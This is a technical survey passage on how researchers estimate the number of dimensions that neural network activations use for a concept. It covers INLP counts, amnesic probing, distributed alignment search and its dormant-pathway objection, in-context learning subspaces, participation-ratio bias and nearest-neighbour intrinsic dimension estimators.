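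| $a$ | Predicted $R^2$ after one round | Runs with a second round | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 of 20 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 0 of 20 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 20 of 20 | 4.35 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 20 of 20 | 5.75 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 20 of 20 | 5.90 |

At $a = 0.25$, some information about the position remained, but too little to pass the threshold. At $a = 1$, the average count was 5.75 rounds of two directions each, or more than 11 directions in a four-dimensional space. The count can exceed four because this version projects with each probe's raw weights, which can point partly along directions that earlier rounds removed. Such a projection removes only part of what is left and puts some of it back into those earlier directions.

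The count also depends on the number of examples. With 500 examples, even the unmixed data passed a second round in 45% of runs, but it never did with 1,000 or more.

Sampling noise is a bigger problem in wide models. Jin and colleagues simulated 1,024 independent coordinates, with a label that depended only on the sign of the first. They estimated the difference between the class averages from a sample, deleted that direction, and trained a new probe on fresh data. Its AUC was 0.881 when they estimated the direction from 100 examples, 0.754 with 1,000 and 0.572 with 8,000. Deleting the true direction gave 0.499. A new probe can therefore succeed after one deletion simply because the deleted direction was slightly wrong.

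The same thing happens with real text. *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?* (Kiepura, Ash and colleagues, 2026) used LEACE to remove language information from embeddings of Swiss legal documents in German, French and Italian. On documents not used to fit the edit, linear probes for language still reached an AUC of 0.577 for one collection and 0.644 for another.

### Affine invariance

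An affine map multiplies every activation by an invertible matrix $A$ and may add a constant vector. It loses no information because it can be undone, and every linear probe on the old activations has a counterpart on the new ones that makes the same predictions. A quantity is affine-invariant if no such map can change it. The sufficient dimension and the guarding rank are affine-invariant, but lengths and angles are not. A shear, an affine map that slants a square into a parallelogram, turns the activations with $a = 0$ into those with $a = 1$. INLP's count changes because the procedure removes directions perpendicular to one another, and the shear changes which directions are perpendicular.

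One remedy is to measure angles with the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the original activations. Two weight vectors then count as perpendicular if the scores they produce are uncorrelated. In the example with $a = 1$, the first probe's score is proportional to $S$, and the new rule subtracts $S$ from the first coordinate alone:

$$(S+N,\ N) - S\,(1,\ 0) = (N,\ N)$$

No information about the label remains, so the count is 1, as it is when $a = 0$. In the simulation with eight quantities, the covariance rule gave a count of 2 in every trial. A researcher can apply this rule, which relies on the same geometry as LEACE, by whitening the activations, running INLP and then undoing the whitening.

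But whitening doesn't reveal a concept's true dimension. Jin and colleagues prove that the count is the same in all coordinate systems if the researcher fixes any rule for lengths and angles and transforms it, the probe's penalty and any tie-breaking rule along with the coordinates. Whitening takes its rule from the covariance matrix, but a researcher could equally use ordinary angles in the $a = 0$ coordinates, which gives a count of 1 in every coordinate system, or in the $a = 1$ coordinates, which gives 2. Researchers who use the same rule will agree on the count, but invariance is not a reason to prefer one rule over another.

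The covariance matrix also depends on the sampled texts. In the imaginary room, adding very formal and very informal texts would increase the variance of the height coordinate and so change the whitening, even though the model stays the same. If there are fewer examples than dimensions, the estimated matrix has no inverse. The usual fixes are to shrink it towards an unweighted matrix or to set a minimum variance, but both generally remove the invariance.

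Jin and colleagues also tested how the choice of coordinates affects the results, using activations from the video model V-JEPA2 and a label for whether a hand was touching an object. Before any removal, the probe's AUC was 0.822 in both the original and stretched coordinates. After ten rounds of removal, a new probe's AUC averaged 0.665 in the original coordinates and 0.776 in the stretched ones, and it was higher in the stretched coordinates in all 25 comparisons. The team treats this as a test of the procedure and doesn't claim to have measured how many dimensions represent contact.

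### Whether a model's own coordinates are special

A shear is harmless in theory, but it can change what a trained language model computes. Many models use RMSNorm, which divides an activation by the root mean square of its coordinates. If a researcher sheared the activation first, RMSNorm would divide by a different number, and adjusting the next layer's weights couldn't undo the change for every input. *How to track your tangent space* argues on these grounds that the ordinary way of measuring length in a model's activations is "not arbitrary", and adds that the residual stream, as a running sum, gives the zero vector a special role. It reports only a preliminary study of other ways of measuring length.

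Training is another good reason to care about angles in a model's own coordinates. Adam, a common optimiser, adjusts the step size separately for each weight, so training in sheared coordinates would generally produce a different network. Rotations preserve angles, and in Jin and colleagues' tests, 20 random rotations left INLP's results unchanged apart from rounding error.

Even with the coordinates fixed, the count does not give the number of dimensions. One model could store two concepts in the same coordinate system, the first as in the $a = 0$ case and the second as in the $a = 1$ case. Their counts would be 1 and 2, although a single direction is enough to read or remove either concept. The concepts differ only in that the model stores the second along a direction that also carries something else. This correlation may be worth knowing about, but the count mixes it with the number of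 dimensions and the amount of data.

Jin and colleagues don't object to the count as a description of a stated procedure. A representation may still be guarded against linear probes after INLP, and the video study's experiments on steering the model are still evidence about the subspace it used. Jin and colleagues ask researchers who report a count to state the rule for angles, the probe's loss and penalty, the sample, and the stopping rule.

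### Persona ranks in Llama and Qwen

An October 2026 study shows how easily a count can turn into a claim about two models. Malik and ElSherief (2026), in *Extracting Persona Subspaces through Iterative Nullspace Projection for Modulation*, studied six personas in the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They gave each model 350 mathematics problems, with an instruction such as "You are an assistant that uses emoji" or with the neutral "You are an assistant". They averaged the activations over all the input tokens and ran INLP until a logistic regression could barely tell the two kinds of prompt apart. These are the ranks of the resulting subspaces at layer 20:

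| Persona | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Uses emoji | 22 | 27 |
| Writes in capitals | 22 | 35 |
| Indian culture | 20 | 33 |
| Replies in Chinese | 23 | 36 |
| Refuses to answer | 22 | 26 |
| Frustrated | 18 | 28 |

When Malik and ElSherief scaled the component inside the subspace up or down, the persona became stronger or weaker. It weakened more gradually in Llama, and they speculate that this is because Llama represents the same amount of persona in a smaller subspace.

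The ranks don't support that explanation. The label has two classes, so the guarding rank against linear probes is at most 1 for every persona in both models. Ranks of 18 to 36 reflect how many rounds INLP took. Qwen's higher ranks could mean that its persona directions correlate more with other things it represents, that its activations vary more unevenly, or that the probes estimated its directions less accurately. The sample had only 350 problems for activations with thousands of coordinates, so estimation error probably added rounds in both models. Malik and ElSherief found that using fewer problems had little effect on steering, but they didn't show whether the ranks were stable. Layer 20 is also relatively deeper in Qwen, which has 28 layers compared with Llama's 32.

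Some of the rounds may remove directions unrelated to personas. INLP removes any difference that helps the probe, and every persona instruction is longer than the neutral one, which affects an average over all the tokens.

The study's checks on Llama show that INLP measures dimensionality only indirectly. After about 20 rounds, linear probes were close to chance on held-out prompts, at 49% to 55% accuracy. But the difference between the two average activations kept 12% to 25% of its original length, and nonlinear probes could still identify the persona with 63% to 79% accuracy.

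The emoji persona gives some evidence about what the later directions do. Malik and ElSherief steered Llama with only the first direction, then with the first two, and so on up to the full subspace. Responses averaged 9.50 emoji with one direction and 13.52 with all of them, so the later directions had some effect, but most of the emoji appeared with the first. Probes on what remained showed that the later rounds also removed information about the content of the response.

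Testing whether personas occupy fewer dimensions in Llama would require a more detailed label than "persona" or "no persona". A researcher could record several traits of each response, such as its language, tone and use of emoji, and estimate the sufficient dimension for all of them together. Unlike the guarding rank of a yes-or-no label, this estimate could differ between the two models.

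## Interventions that test how many dimensions a model uses

A probe or an erasure count shows what a researcher can extract from a model's activations, but the model's later layers may use much less of that information to produce the output. For example, a probe might predict formality perfectly, but if the later layers use only the time of day, changing the encoded formality has no effect on the output. Models can carry unused information like this because whatever an early layer adds to the residual stream can stay there after the model has stopped using it. To find out which dimensions affect the output, researchers have to change the activations and observe how the output changes.

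### Amnesic probing

In an early test of this kind, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (*Amnesic Probing*, 2020) used INLP to remove a grammatical property from BERT's final activation for a word, then passed the result to the layer that predicts words. If BERT uses the property, its predictions should get worse.

Removing any directions may lower accuracy, so as a control they also removed the same number of random directions. In a second control, they gave the property back as an extra input and retrained the prediction layer to see whether accuracy recovered. The table shows their results in percent. BERT's input included the word it had to predict, so its accuracy before any removal was 94%.

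| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Always guessing the most common label | Word prediction, property removed | Word prediction, random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 738 | 76.0 | 11.4 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 585 | 89.5 | 13.2 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 133 | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
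| Start of phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe could detect the start and end of phrases far better than chance, but removing these two properties didn't hurt BERT's performance. Elazar and colleagues concluded that BERT doesn't use phrase boundaries at this layer, though an earlier layer might. The evidence is less clear when BERT has to predict a hidden word, as it was trained to do. In that setting, removing the two properties lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points, while removing random directions lowered it by less than half a point.

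### When random directions are a poor control

The random control works badly when INLP removes nearly all of the dimensions. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeats the experiment for three of the properties and compares INLP with LEACE and with mean projection, which removes one direction per class based on the class averages. The table shows word-prediction accuracy in percent, with the random control in brackets.

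| Edit | Dependency label | Part of speech, fine | Part of speech, coarse |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7 (4.7) | 14.6 (4.9) | 73.0 (90.2) |
| Mean projection | 79.5 (94.0) | 65.4 (93.9) | 86.9 (94.1) |
| LEACE | 86.8 (93.7) | 71.0 (94.0) | 90.2 (94.0) |

For two of the three properties, random removal did more damage than INLP, so the INLP results give no evidence that BERT uses those properties. Random removal did so much damage because it deleted nearly all of the 768-dimensional space for fine-grained tags (765 directions) and all of it for dependency labels (779 directions, more than the space has). Mean projection and LEACE removed at most 45 directions. With these methods, removing the property always did more damage than removing random directions, and accuracy recovered almost completely once the prediction layer received the correct labels.

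The opposite problem arises when an edit removes only a few of many dimensions. In *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023) studied models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. In their test sentences, the answer depends on only two features. One is how the meanings of two nouns are related ("dog" is a kind of "animal"). The other is whether the context allows replacing a noun with a more general one, as "some dogs bark" does, or with a more specific one, as "no animals bark" does.

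In one version of RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, INLP lowered probe accuracy by 40 points for the first feature and 46 for the second, but changed the model's task accuracy by less than 0.1 points in both cases. Even removing the correct answer itself lowered task accuracy by only 1.6 points in this version, although it lowered it by 16.5 in another. Removing a few random directions also had no effect. Three random directions out of 1,024 hold on average 0.3% of the variance, so a control of that size will almost always appear to have no effect. Rozanova and colleagues warn against concluding from an unchanged score that a model doesn't use a feature. Their warning also applies to the result on phrase boundaries in BERT, which came from removing only 22 and 36 directions.

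They suggest that the activations store the information redundantly. It may also be that the classifier on top of RoBERTa uses nonlinear information that INLP does not remove, since RoBERTa's standard classifier has a hidden layer. They treat this classifier as linear, but a linear classifier could hardly stay accurate once no linear probe could predict the answer.

An alternative test deleted everything except the directions that INLP had found. Keeping more directions for the answer or for the noun relation raised task accuracy quickly, but keeping more for the context feature raised it little faster than keeping random ones. This test also needs many random draws, because accuracy with three random dimensions ranged from far below the full model's to equal to it.

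### Distributed alignment search

Distributed alignment search (DAS) swaps part of an activation instead of deleting it. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced the method to test whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. It works like this:

1. Write down an algorithm that might explain the model's behaviour, and choose one of its variables, such as the time of day.
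2. Choose two inputs, a base and a source. Work out what the algorithm would output for the base if the chosen variable had its value from the source.
3. Run the model on both inputs and save their activations at one layer.
4. Rotate both activations, replace the first $k$ coordinates of the base with those of the source, and rotate the result back.
5. Let the model finish its run on the base from this edited activation, and compare its output with the algorithm's.
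6. Repeat for many pairs, using gradient descent to adjust the rotation (but not the model) until the outputs agree as often as possible.
7. Measure the share of new pairs for which they agree. This share is the interchange intervention accuracy.
8. Repeat the search for other values of $k$.

If the columns of the $d \times k$ matrix $Q$ are the directions that the rotation turns into the first $k$ coordinates, the edit is

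$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + QQ^\top(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})$$

The smallest $k$ that comes within a stated tolerance of the best accuracy is an estimate of the causal dimension.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the rotation with a tiny network that outputs "true" only if both of its inputs are 1. Its hidden layer rotates the inputs $(x_1, x_2)$ by 20 degrees to give $(h_1, h_2)$, and the network outputs "true" if $h_1 + h_2 > 1.8$. If the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1), changing the first input to 1 should change the output from "false" to "true". But copying $h_1$ from the source gives a sum of 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the output stays "false". If the researcher first rotates the hidden layer back by 20 degrees, each coordinate matches one input. Copying the first coordinate and then rotating forward again gives a sum of 1.88, so the output is "true". Each input therefore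 has a causal dimension of 1, but neither lies along a single neuron.

Plain DAS requires a separate search for each $k$. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a version that learns how many coordinates to swap, using a mask with values between 0 and 1. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS more generally, with any learnable, invertible function in place of the rotation. If that function can be curved, the count no longer measures linear dimensions. For example, it could turn most of the imaginary 24-hour dial into a single coordinate, the angle.

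A perfect score doesn't prove that the subspace represents the variable the researcher had in mind. Geiger and colleagues reached 100% on a language task with a variable for whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". Closer inspection showed that the subspace held the identities of the two words, not the relation between them, so its size reflects how the model stores two words.

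### What steering, erasure and swapping say about rank

Steering adds a multiple of one vector to the activations. If this changes the output, the direction has some influence, but the concept could occupy one dimension or fifty. Erasure doesn't show how many dimensions the concept occupies either, because for any yes-or-no label, removing one direction is enough to block linear probes. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how models represent whether an answer is correct, distinguishes evidence that a direction has influence from evidence of how many dimensions a model uses, and bases its claim about causal rank only on DAS, with $k$ from 1 to 32.

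A successful swap of $k$ dimensions shows that $k$ dimensions at that layer are enough to change the behaviour for those inputs. This gives only an upper bound on the causal dimension, because a smaller subspace that the search missed might also work. The bound also depends on the variable. If a variable has only two values, moving along one direction may be enough to switch between them, even if the model stores much more detail.

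### The dormant-pathway objection

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that swapping a subspace can change the output even if the model doesn't normally use that subspace for the concept. This happens when the subspace combines a "disconnected" direction, which varies with the concept but has no effect on the output, with a "dormant" direction, which can affect the output but doesn't vary with the concept.

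Suppose part of a model has two coordinates, and the rest of the model reads only the second. Input A gives (1, 0) and input B gives (−1, 0). The first coordinate distinguishes the inputs, but the rest of the model receives 0 in both cases. Now swap along the diagonal direction $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$:

- A's projection onto $v$ is $1/\sqrt{2}$ and B's is $-1/\sqrt{2}$, a difference of $\sqrt{2}$.
- Adding $\sqrt{2}\,v = (1, 1)$ to B's activation gives (0, 1).
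- The rest of the model now receives 1 instead of 0.

The swap changed the output by producing an activation that neither input produces. Copying A's entire activation into B would have changed nothing. A search for the direction with the largest effect will still find the diagonal, because swapping along a direction at an angle $\varphi$ to the first coordinate changes what the model receives by $\sin 2\varphi$, which is greatest at 45 degrees.

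Makelov and colleagues expect this problem mainly in a transformer's MLP layers, which expand the activation and then compress it again, and consider the residual stream less prone to it. In the smallest GPT-2, a matrix compresses 3,072 hidden values into 768, so at least 2,304 directions are disconnected. They tested sentences in which the model has to work out which of two people received something. Using DAS, they found a direction in an MLP layer that seemed to encode the order of the names, although earlier work had found that this layer contributed almost nothing to the task. They also found a direction that does encode the order, and confirmed its role with further experiments on the model's mechanism.

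Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because it also covers intuitive and desirable explanations. In their view, the illusions found in practice came from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their subspaces.

Part of the difficulty is that the network in the example can also be described as having two diagonals, $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, that both vary with the concept and affect the output, but whose effects cancel out. On that description, the swap along one diagonal reveals a real representation whose effect the other normally cancels. Makelov and colleagues consider this possible but unlikely, because nearly every MLP layer between two communicating parts of a model would then need to contain such a cancelling pair.

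The objection means that the smallest $k$ found by optimisation is the number of dimensions needed to control the output, which may be smaller than the number the model normally uses. In the example, the search returns 1 for a component that contributes nothing. A simple check is to swap the whole component. If that has no effect but swapping a small part of it does, the small part probably works through a dormant pathway. A researcher can also remove the disconnected part of the direction and repeat the swap. In the example, this leaves (0, 1), along which A and B don't differ, so the effect disappears.

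### Seventy dimensions or 1,180

In-context learning is a model's ability to learn a task from examples in its prompt. Two studies from 2026 looked for the subspace that models use for it, and one found more than fifteen times as many dimensions as the other. Neither chose its subspace by maximising the effect of a swap, so dormant pathways are less of a concern.

*In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* used 34 factual relations, such as country to capital, with 12 examples per prompt. The team computed the covariance between Llama-3-8B's activations at layer 30 and the output layer's vectors for the correct answers. They kept just enough of the strongest directions to account for 98% of the total squared strength, which gave 61 to 74 dimensions, depending on the number of prompts and examples.

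They then damaged the prompts, for instance by shuffling the answers in the examples, which lowered accuracy from 66.0% to 40.0%. Copying 73 dimensions from the intact run raised it to 60.5%, recovering 78.8% of the loss. Copying the other 4,023 had no effect. In another test, they transferred the effect of 12 examples into a run with no examples. Transferring only the other dimensions gave 58% accuracy, compared with about 66% for the 73 dimensions and 75% for the full model, so the 73-dimensional subspace doesn't hold everything useful.

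Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, asked models to name objects from descriptions, using a database of 1,854 objects. Without using labels, they looked for directions that layers 38 to 79 of Llama-3.1-70B share. To decide how many directions to keep, they shuffled the objects separately in each layer 500 times and kept the directions whose agreement across layers exceeded the 95th percentile of the shuffled results. This left 1,180 of 8,192 dimensions.

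With prompts damaged in three ways, copying this subspace restored 88% to 98% of the lost log-probability of the correct word at the best layers, far more than copying random subspaces of the same size. These figures aren't comparable with the 78.8% above, which refers to accuracy. Deleting the subspace at the most sensitive layers cut the probability of the correct word to less than about 37% of its original value, but not to zero.

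Xu and colleagues' method returned 1,245 dimensions for Llama-3-8B, the model used in the other study, so model size doesn't explain the gap. The remaining differences are the task, the method for finding directions and the rule for choosing how many to keep.

The rule alone could produce a gap this large. Suppose there are 70 directions with a strength of 1 and 1,000 with a strength of 0.03. The weak ones hold 1.3% of the total squared strength, so the 98% rule keeps 70 directions. A permutation test could keep all 1,070 if the weak ones are reliably stronger than chance.

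The methods also measure different things, because the permutation test can count directions that the model doesn't use. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so later layers share whatever earlier ones added, whether or not it matters for the task. For models with widths from 3,584 to 8,192, the test's results all lie between 1,180 and 1,292, which suggests that they depend more on the set of objects than on the model's width.

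The task probably contributes too, since telling 1,854 objects apart takes more information than telling 34 relations apart. But the lower count also reflects differences between answer words, because the method used the answers rather than labels for the 34 relations, which could give at most 33 dimensions. In a translation task where the model only had to infer whether to reply in French or Spanish, the same method returned 92 dimensions.

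Neither study varied the task, method and rule separately, so we can't tell how much each contributes. Xu and colleagues tested subspaces of 64 to 2,048 dimensions. Copying larger subspaces kept having a larger effect, and copying 2,048 dimensions restored more than copying 1,180, so the permutation test doesn't mark the point where the model stops using further dimensions. The paper that reports the lower count also says that its number depends on the estimator and the 98% threshold, and that there may be no single "true" rank.

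Random subspaces of equal size are a tougher control for large subspaces than for small ones, because a larger random subspace contains more of the difference between two activations. On average, it contains 1.8% of the squared difference if it has 73 of 4,096 dimensions, 14% if it has 1,180 of 8,192, and 75% if it has 1,537 of 2,048, which is the size Xu and colleagues' method returned for Qwen2.5-3B. In that model, random subspaces often did as well as the chosen one or better. Xu and colleagues suggest that smaller models rely on more diffuse representations, but the random subspaces could also have done well simply because they were so large.

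## Dimension estimates that use no labels

Xu and colleagues found their 1,180-dimensional subspace without labels, by looking for directions that many layers share. Other label-free methods need only one layer's activations on a set of texts. They take little work because there are no examples to label or probes to train, and researchers often use them to compare layers or models. But they measure how widely the activations vary overall, which can differ greatly from the number of dimensions a particular concept takes up.

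### Counting directions by variance

The simplest method counts the principal components needed to reach a stated share of the variance, such as the 95% used in *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (2026). The participation ratio needs no cut-off. It equals 1 when all the variance lies along one direction and $d$ when all $d$ directions have the same variance (*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, 2026). The entropy-based version of effective rank has the same range but is more sensitive to a long tail of weak directions.

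These measures can disagree widely. Suppose a model's activations have ten directions with a variance of 1 each and 1,000 directions with a variance of 0.01 each. Each group then holds half of the total variance.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Components for 50% of the variance | 10 |
| Participation ratio | 40 |
| Effective rank (entropy version) | 200 |
| Components for 95% of the variance | 910 |

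The estimate also depends on whether the researcher first subtracts the average activation, which is called centring. Suppose that in the imaginary room, formality has a variance of 1/2, like the two floor coordinates, but an average of 10. The participation ratio is 3 with centring but only 1.02 without it, because the distance from the origin to the average then counts as variation.

These numbers don't measure the dimension of a particular concept, because the calculation doesn't separate variation due to the concept from other variation. In the example with 1,010 directions, each weak direction accounts for 0.05% of the variance. If a concept were stored along one of them, deleting that direction would hardly change the participation ratio, even if a probe could read the concept perfectly.

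A researcher can get closer to the dimension of a single concept by choosing texts that differ only in that concept, or by averaging the activations for each of its values, as Gurnee and colleagues did for character counts. But both approaches need labels, because the researcher has to know the concept's value in each text to choose the texts or average their activations. Any unintended difference between the chosen texts still adds to the estimate.

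### Too few inputs

The participation ratio also tends to be too low when it comes from a small sample. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, worked out the size of this bias for $P$ inputs and $Q$ neurons, which in a language model are the coordinates of the activation vector. On average,

$$\frac{1}{\text{estimate}} \approx \frac{1}{P} + \frac{1}{Q} + \frac{1}{\text{true value}}$$

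The smallest of the three numbers has the most influence, as with resistors connected in parallel. The true value is the participation ratio with unlimited inputs and neurons. The approximation assumes that the inputs and neurons are random samples, that $P$, $Q$ and the true value are all large, that the inputs produce activations of similar length, and that the neurons are about equally active.

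The bias arises because the calculation pairs each input with itself. The participation ratio can be written as

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\text{average of } x \cdot x\right)^2}{\text{average of } (x \cdot y)^2}$$

where $x$ and $y$ are the centred activations for two independently chosen inputs. In a sample of 100 inputs, 1% of all pairs consist of an input and itself. Suppose every $x \cdot x$ equals 1 and the true value is 100. Then $(x \cdot y)^2$ averages 0.01 for different inputs but is 1 for the self-pairs. The self-pairs therefore roughly double the denominator, from 0.01 to about 0.02, and the estimate falls from 100 to about 50.

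Chun and colleagues correct this by leaving out the terms that use the same input or the same neuron more than once. This makes the estimates of the numerator and denominator unbiased. Their ratio still has a small bias, because a ratio of unbiased estimates is generally biased.

They tested the correction on simulated data with a true dimension of 50. Each input and each neuron had a random vector of 50 numbers, and the neuron's activation was the dot product of the two vectors plus a little noise. They varied the number of inputs with the number of neurons fixed at 100, and varied the number of neurons with the number of inputs fixed at 200. The corrected estimate stayed close to 50 in both cases, with a very small bias when there were very few inputs or neurons. For 200 inputs and 100 neurons, the formula predicts an uncorrected estimate of about 29.

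Sampling neurons is a serious problem in neuroscience, where electrodes record from only a tiny part of the brain. In a language model, researchers can record every coordinate, but they can try only a small sample of the texts the model might read. The table shows the formula's predicted estimates for a model of width 4,096.

| Inputs | True value 50 | True value 100 | True value 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
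| 100 | 33 | 49 | 89 |
| 1,000 | 47 | 89 | 446 |
| 10,000 | 49 | 97 | 744 |

With 100 inputs, true values of 50 and 100 give estimates of about 33 and 49, so a twofold difference shrinks to a ratio of about 1.5. A tenfold difference, between 100 and 1,000, shrinks to a ratio of 1.8. The estimate cannot exceed 99, because 100 centred points span at most 99 dimensions. The $1/Q$ term hardly matters in the first row, but it accounts for most of the shortfall when the true value is 1,000 and there are 10,000 inputs. Correcting for the limited number of inputs is enough if the question concerns only the 4,096 coordinates the model actually has.

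Chun and colleagues also tried the correction on Llama 3, using 483 sentences in each of nine languages. They computed each language's participation ratio from the activations at the last token of each sentence, then repeated the calculation on random subsets of the sentences. Correcting only for inputs worked as well as the full correction, while correcting only for neurons was no better than no correction. With a tenth of the sentences, about 48 per language, the uncorrected estimate was much too low, though it still showed roughly how dimensionality changed from layer to layer. Because the true value for Llama 3 is unknown, this test shows only that the corrected estimate is stable across sample sizes. The evidence that it is accurate comes from the simulation.

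The correction doesn't compensate for a poor choice of texts. If all the sentences come from news articles, the corrected estimate describes only the model's activations on news articles.

### A few very large coordinates

The formula's assumption that neurons are about equally active often fails in language models. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports that every transformer it examined had a handful of coordinates 10 to 100 times larger than the median. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the largest coordinate held about 9% of the variance on average, ranging from 1% to 17% across models, and that the top five together held about 19%.

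Because the participation ratio squares the eigenvalues, a single coordinate with 9% of the variance can greatly reduce it. If one coordinate holds a share $s$ of the variance, the participation ratio is at most $1/s^2$, however evenly the rest is spread. This limit is 123 for a share of 9% and 35 for a share of 17%. In a model with a width of 4,096 and perfectly even variance, raising one coordinate's share to 9% would cut the participation ratio from 4,096 to about 120.

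Activations are much more extreme in some models, reaching about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, according to *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025). In models with such large values in their middle layers, one or two components explain 50% to 90% of the variance there. Models whose activations grow gradually, such as Llama 3 8B, need hundreds of components at every depth. A comparison of participation ratios between these two groups would mostly reflect a few coordinates and reveal little about how compactly either group represents a concept.

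To check for this problem, *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* recomputes its measures after clipping the five highest-variance coordinates to within three standard deviations of their averages. This removes rare spikes, but a coordinate that varies widely on every text would keep most of its variance. Leaving out the highest-variance coordinates is a stricter test. If the participation ratio then rises from 35 to several hundred, the original value was low mainly because of those coordinates.

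### Intrinsic dimension from nearest neighbours

The measures so far count linear directions, so they give at least 2 for the imaginary 24-hour dial. Nearest-neighbour methods can recover its intrinsic dimension of 1. They work because, in $m$ dimensions, doubling the radius of a small ball multiplies the number of points inside it by about $2^m$. When $m$ is large, the number of points grows quickly with distance, so a point's second-nearest neighbour is usually only slightly farther away than its nearest.

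Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, turned this into an estimator called TwoNN:

1. For each point, find the distances $r_1$ and $r_2$ to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours.
2. Compute the ratio $\mu = r_2/r_1$.
3. Find the $m$ that best fits the ratios to the distribution they should follow in $m$ dimensions, for which the probability that $\mu$ exceeds a value $t$ is $t^{-m}$.

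The second neighbour is at least twice as far away as the first for half of the points on a line, a quarter of the points on a plane, and about one point in a thousand in ten dimensions. The density of the points cancels out of the ratio, provided it is roughly constant as far as the second neighbour. A version of the estimator based on maximum likelihood, for $n$ points, is

$$\hat m = \frac{n-1}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln \mu_i}$$

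Facco and colleagues fitted a straight line instead. On 2,500 points from a flat sheet rolled up in three dimensions, they got 2.01.

TwoNN is sensitive to noise because it uses only each point's nearest neighbours. Facco and colleagues simulated a plane with slight noise in 20 other directions. With about 1,000 points, TwoNN gave the correct estimate of 2. With many more points, neighbours were so close together that the distances between them mostly reflected the noise, and the estimate rose. A language model normally computes the same activations every time it processes a given text, so for language models "noise" means the many small differences between texts that are unrelated to the structure of interest.

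*The generalized ratios intrinsic dimension estimator* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2022) introduced GRIDE, which uses more distant neighbours by comparing a point's distances to its $n_1$-th and $n_2$-th nearest neighbours, such as the 100th and 200th. Denti and colleagues tested it on 5,000 points along a noisy spiral, whose true dimension was 1 because only the position along the curve was free to vary.

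| Estimator | Neighbours compared | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| TwoNN | 1st and 2nd | 2.99 |
| GRIDE | 2nd and 4th | 3.01 |
| GRIDE | 100th and 200th | 2.70 |
| GRIDE | 250th and 500th | 1.56 |
| GRIDE | 750th and 1,500th | 1.00 |

The true dimension is known in a simulation but not for real activations, so researchers try a range of neighbourhood sizes and look for a stretch where the estimate barely changes. They can't just choose the largest neighbourhood, because the density of points may vary across it and the surface they lie on may curve. *Scale adaptive and robust intrinsic dimension estimation via optimal neighbourhood identification* (2024) describes this trade-off and a method that chooses a neighbourhood size separately for each point.

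Sparse sampling causes the opposite error. The average ratio $\mu$ is $m/(m-1)$, which is 1.11 in 10 dimensions and 1.01 in 100, so high dimensions are hard to tell apart. Filling a space evenly also takes exponentially more points as the dimension grows. A grid of 10,000 points in 20 dimensions would have fewer than two positions along each axis. *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2021) therefore treats such estimates in high dimensions as lower bounds. GRIDE has the same weakness. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) tested it on evenly spread points in up to 50 dimensions and found its estimates accurate in 2 and 5 dimensions but too low in higher dimensions, and lower still with larger neighbourhoods.

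### The rise and fall across layers

In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) used GRIDE to estimate intrinsic dimension across the layers of five models with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, including Llama 3 8B and Pythia 6.9B. They took 50,000 passages of 20 tokens from each of three collections of text, split them into five groups, and recorded the activation at the last token of each passage. They looked for a range of neighbourhood sizes over which the estimate was stable, and usually compared the distances to roughly the 32nd and 64th nearest neighbours.

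Intrinsic dimension was in the tens, far below the models' width. In four of the five models, it rose from about layer 6 or 7 and had mostly fallen by layer 20. In the fifth, OPT 6.7B, it peaked later, at about layers 17 to 23. All five models had another, usually smaller peak near the end of the network.

The main peak seems to depend on what the models learn about language. When Cheng and colleagues shuffled the words in the texts, intrinsic dimension stayed low in every layer. In Pythia, the peak grew during training and was higher in larger versions. Probes for grammar and meaning reached about their best accuracy within the peak, while probes for superficial properties such as sentence length got worse.

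Cheng and colleagues also compared the peaks with how well the models predicted text, using 15 combinations of a model and a text collection. The peak tended to start earlier when prediction was better (a rank correlation of 0.65 between the peak's starting layer and prediction error). Better prediction also tended to go with a higher peak, but this correlation was weaker and could easily be due to chance (−0.46, $p = 0.09$). Even the first result is based on only five models, and combinations that share a model are not independent.

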